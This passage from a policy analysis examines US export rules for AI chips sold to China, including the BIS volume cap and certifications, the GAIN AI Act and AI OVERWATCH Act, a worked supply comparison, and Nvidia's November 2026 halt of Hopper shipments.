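It is less clear that each company kept to its own cap. Tencent, ByteDance and Didi each got approval for 75,000 AMD chips, 225,000 in total. If those were all MI325Xs, AMD would have to ship at least 450,000 of them to American customers before it could deliver them all to China. AMD doesn't publish sales by model, but that would be a lot for a chip that has sold far less well than Nvidia's. BIS may have left the cap to be checked at export, or it may have approved more than the cap allows.

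Khawam wrote in March that 900,000 chips would be about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026. Epoch AI's September forecast for Huawei is higher, so the allowance now looks roughly equal to Huawei's output for the year. The allowance would still add a lot to China's supply, but it is only about 4 percent of Nvidia's total output, so the cap keeps China's licensed supply well below America's.

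That depends on the performance limits not changing. If BIS raised them to admit Blackwell and kept the same formula, shipping 5 million Blackwells to American customers would allow 2.5 million to be sold to China.

The cap works best against a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was. Such a chip has no American sales, so a cap of half those sales would be zero. BIS's summary of the rule also requires a chip to have already been on sale in the United States in January 2026, but the binding text omits this condition. The cap may therefore be the only thing stopping Nvidia from designing a new chip for Chinese customers that falls just under the limits.

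The cap does little for an American company waiting for chips, because it compares two totals and doesn't account for unfilled orders. If American customers ordered 1.5 million chips and received 1 million, the cap would still let the seller send 500,000 to China.

### Who checks the certifications

The laboratory confirms the chip's TPP, memory speed, memory capacity and connection speed on samples that it chooses itself. It must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. This is the best-designed check in the rule, though an H200's performance is easy to confirm because it is already well known.

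Sellers submit their own data on supply, and no outside body checks their claims. BIS says it "will routinely confirm" the relevant parts "using any methods it deems appropriate". A seller can apply with only a promise to send the certifications before export, so BIS can approve a sale before receiving them.

BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each. Such estimates are a formality in American rulemaking, but a seller would almost certainly need more than 17 minutes to work out what the world's foundries would have made without the Chinese order.

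The foundry certification is hard to verify because BIS would need to know what TSMC would otherwise have done with the same production lines, and TSMC isn't the applicant. The certification also addresses the wrong bottleneck, since high-bandwidth memory was probably the scarcest input in 2026 and the supply certifications don't mention it. The promise not to delay American orders should still cover delays caused by a memory shortage, but it allows for normal lead times, which lengthen in a shortage.

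Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges", especially because buyers can redirect chips inside China. Chris McGuire went further, arguing that no policy of selling AI chips to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, so the United States should sell none. His argument is strong on what happens after delivery, when BIS depends on the buyer's word, but weaker on supply, because the order records are in California and BIS could ask for them. It isn't public whether BIS has done so, and its approval of New Matrix, the company with the empty office, gives little reason to think it checks closely.

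### The GAIN AI Act

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act would have strengthened the protection for American buyers by requiring chip sellers to serve them first. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which senators approved 77 to 20, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*.

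The act would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding orders from American customers before exporting advanced chips, and barred them from offering foreign buyers better prices. Supporters differ on which exports it covered. MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, says chipmakers would have had to serve American customers before selling "abroad", while Khawam says the requirement applied to sales to China and other countries of concern.

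To comply, Nvidia would have needed to keep a dated list of unfilled American orders, offer those customers the chips before asking to export them, and compare its Chinese prices with its American ones.

The act would have been much stricter if an American order for any advanced chip, not just the same model, blocked a sale to China. By late 2025 few American buyers wanted H200s, so Nvidia could have filled their H200 orders quickly and sold the rest to China. But Blackwells have a backlog as long as demand exceeds supply. If those orders counted, the duty to serve Americans first would have amounted to a ban on sales to China until the shortage ended.

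Senator Warren said the amendment would "address the long wait times that U.S. companies face", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lobbied for it, as did Microsoft, which buys large numbers of chips and competes with Chinese cloud companies. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, as Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* reports. Microsoft and Nvidia took the sides one would expect from their businesses, which is a reason to discount what they said about the national interest.

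Nvidia's opposition to a duty to serve Americans first is hard to reconcile with its claim that Chinese sales never make Americans wait. If the claim were true, the duty would have added little beyond paperwork. The company may have feared the stricter reading, under which one unfilled order from a small start-up could hold up a large export.

The House had left the act out of its version of the defense bill, so its inclusion depended on the negotiators who merge the House and Senate versions. Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, Huang met Trump, and the final bill left it out. Trump allowed H200 sales within weeks. The certifications in the January rule have the same purpose as the act, but the rule relies on sellers to say whether they have met it.

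### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act was originally meant to give Congress a say in each sale. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it, and the committee approved it 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026, six days after the new rule took effect.

Under the House version, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a license for chips such as the H200, or 60 days around the summer recess. Congress could use that time to pass a joint resolution blocking the sale. Commerce would have to refuse every application for more powerful chips, including Blackwell. It would also have to refuse any chip first sold after January 1, 2026 that exceeded a much lower threshold, so that Nvidia couldn't design another chip like the H20.

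The review is modeled on the law on arms sales. Congress has introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale, because the president can veto them. Khawam argues that the arms-sale review still matters because officials usually negotiate with committee leaders before giving formal notice, and drop or change sales that would cause trouble. That practice took decades to develop and required a State Department willing to wait. The Commerce Department approved nearly 880,000 chips in five months and may be less willing to do so.

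Senator Banks introduced a Senate version on April 30 with Warren and four others. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) sets the threshold for the most restricted chips at a TPP of 21,000, the same as the January rule. Before approving a license for a less powerful chip, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale wouldn't reduce the chips available to Americans, "including all of the major subcomponents". The bill names high-bandwidth memory as an example. Commerce would also have to submit the analysis behind the certification. This would fix two weaknesses in the January rule, because the government would make the claim itself and the claim would cover memory.

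The bill would also cancel every existing license for chips going to China and freeze new ones until Commerce and other agencies sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for a hard line on China, argued that American companies shouldn't have to wait for chips behind customers in countries of concern.

The White House opposed the bill. When a social media post called it an assault on presidential authority, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied, "Correct." A few days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers had posted similar attacks on it, and two of them made the same typo. Mast blamed Nvidia, which has not confirmed any connection. In August three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders supporting this bill and two other chip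 bills, and Semafor reported that the White House still objected.

The version that reached the defense bill is narrower. According to a July summary from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), it would keep Trump's ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months. For weaker chips, Commerce would certify that exports wouldn't undermine American supply, divert foundry capacity or give unauthorized users remote access. According to Eastland, the text negotiators accepted in December keeps the bar on Blackwell-class chips and also limits renting chips abroad, in language backed by Senator Dave McCormick.

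The congressional review may have been dropped, since *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) described it in late November as part of a separate House bill. If Trump signs the defense bill in late December, an 18-month bar would run until about June 2028, seven months before his term ends. By then Blackwell will be older than the H200 was when he allowed its sale.

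### What each approach does to supply

A made-up example shows how differently these rules work. Suppose Chinese companies want 1 million H200s. Nvidia has 200,000 in stock that no American customer wants and would have to make the other 800,000, using memory that could have gone into B200s for American customers who are waiting. Four H200s use as much memory as three B200s, and memory is the only scarce input. American customers have bought 1.2 million H200s since the chip's launch.

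| Rule, applied alone | H200s sold to China | B200s lost to American buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's certification, taken on trust | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Seller's certification, strictly checked | 200,000 | 0 |
| Cap at 50 percent of American volume | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Priority for American orders of the same chip | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Priority for American orders of any advanced chip | 0 | 0 |
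| Bar on Blackwell-class chips | 1,000,000 | 600,000 |
| Bar on all advanced chips | 0 | 0 |

A strictly checked certification protects American buyers best and costs Nvidia least, because it lets the company sell its old stock. It also requires the most work from BIS. The cap halves the American loss in this example, and officials need only two numbers to apply it. It also limits the damage if the certifications turn out to be false, which may be why the January rule has both.

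The broad form of priority is stricter than necessary because it leaves 200,000 finished chips in a warehouse while Americans wait for a different product. But it would have given customers a reason to complain when a seller ignored it.

The bar on Blackwell sales has no effect in the table because the example is about H200s. A Blackwell sold to China is one that an American customer doesn't get, so the bar would protect a good deal of supply if Trump or a later president wanted to allow those sales. Trump has refused them so far, so for now the bar mainly prevents him from allowing them later.

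The limits on renting could matter more than any row in the table, because the Blackwell chips that Chinese companies rent abroad come from the same supply. BIS's November rule already restricts these rentals, but BIS can withdraw a rule much more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

### Nvidia's withdrawal and the state of the defense bill

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Huang's brief absence, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". She gave no reason. Those sales had brought in about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. Nvidia had also asked to sell Blackwell chips to China, but the administration did not approve the request (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*).

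Dilin Wu, a strategist at the brokerage Pepperstone, thought Nvidia was trying to reassure regulators. The announcement came a day after the Commerce Department published its rule on rented computing and on the same day that Nvidia's board set up a committee on export compliance. But Nvidia wasn't giving up much. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused to take the chips, The Vanguard USA reported. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each in recent months, although the United States had approved up to 75,000. Nvidia probably made the decision mostly because of Beijing's refusal, and announced it when it did because of the scandal.

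Nvidia hasn't said whether the halt is permanent, and the January rule remains in force. The company could resume shipping under its existing licenses unless BIS revokes them or the final AI OVERWATCH text cancels them, as the Senate bill would have done.

As of December 4, 2026, the AI OVERWATCH Act was not law. Senator Scott's agreement the day before had cleared it for inclusion in the defense bill, along with the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, but negotiators had not released the bill's text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, and Trump had to sign it. The House's original version had no comparable chip provisions, so the three measures reached this stage through the Senate's draft and the negotiations.

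The White House usually seeks its last changes at this stage. The GAIN AI Act failed here a year earlier, when the White House lobbied against it. This time congressional leaders have agreed in advance, and Nvidia is in a much weaker position to object. Republican leaders also have a reason to settle the terms now, because Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects Trump to accept almost any provision in the defense bill because he wants the funding, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing. That seems low now that Scott has agreed.
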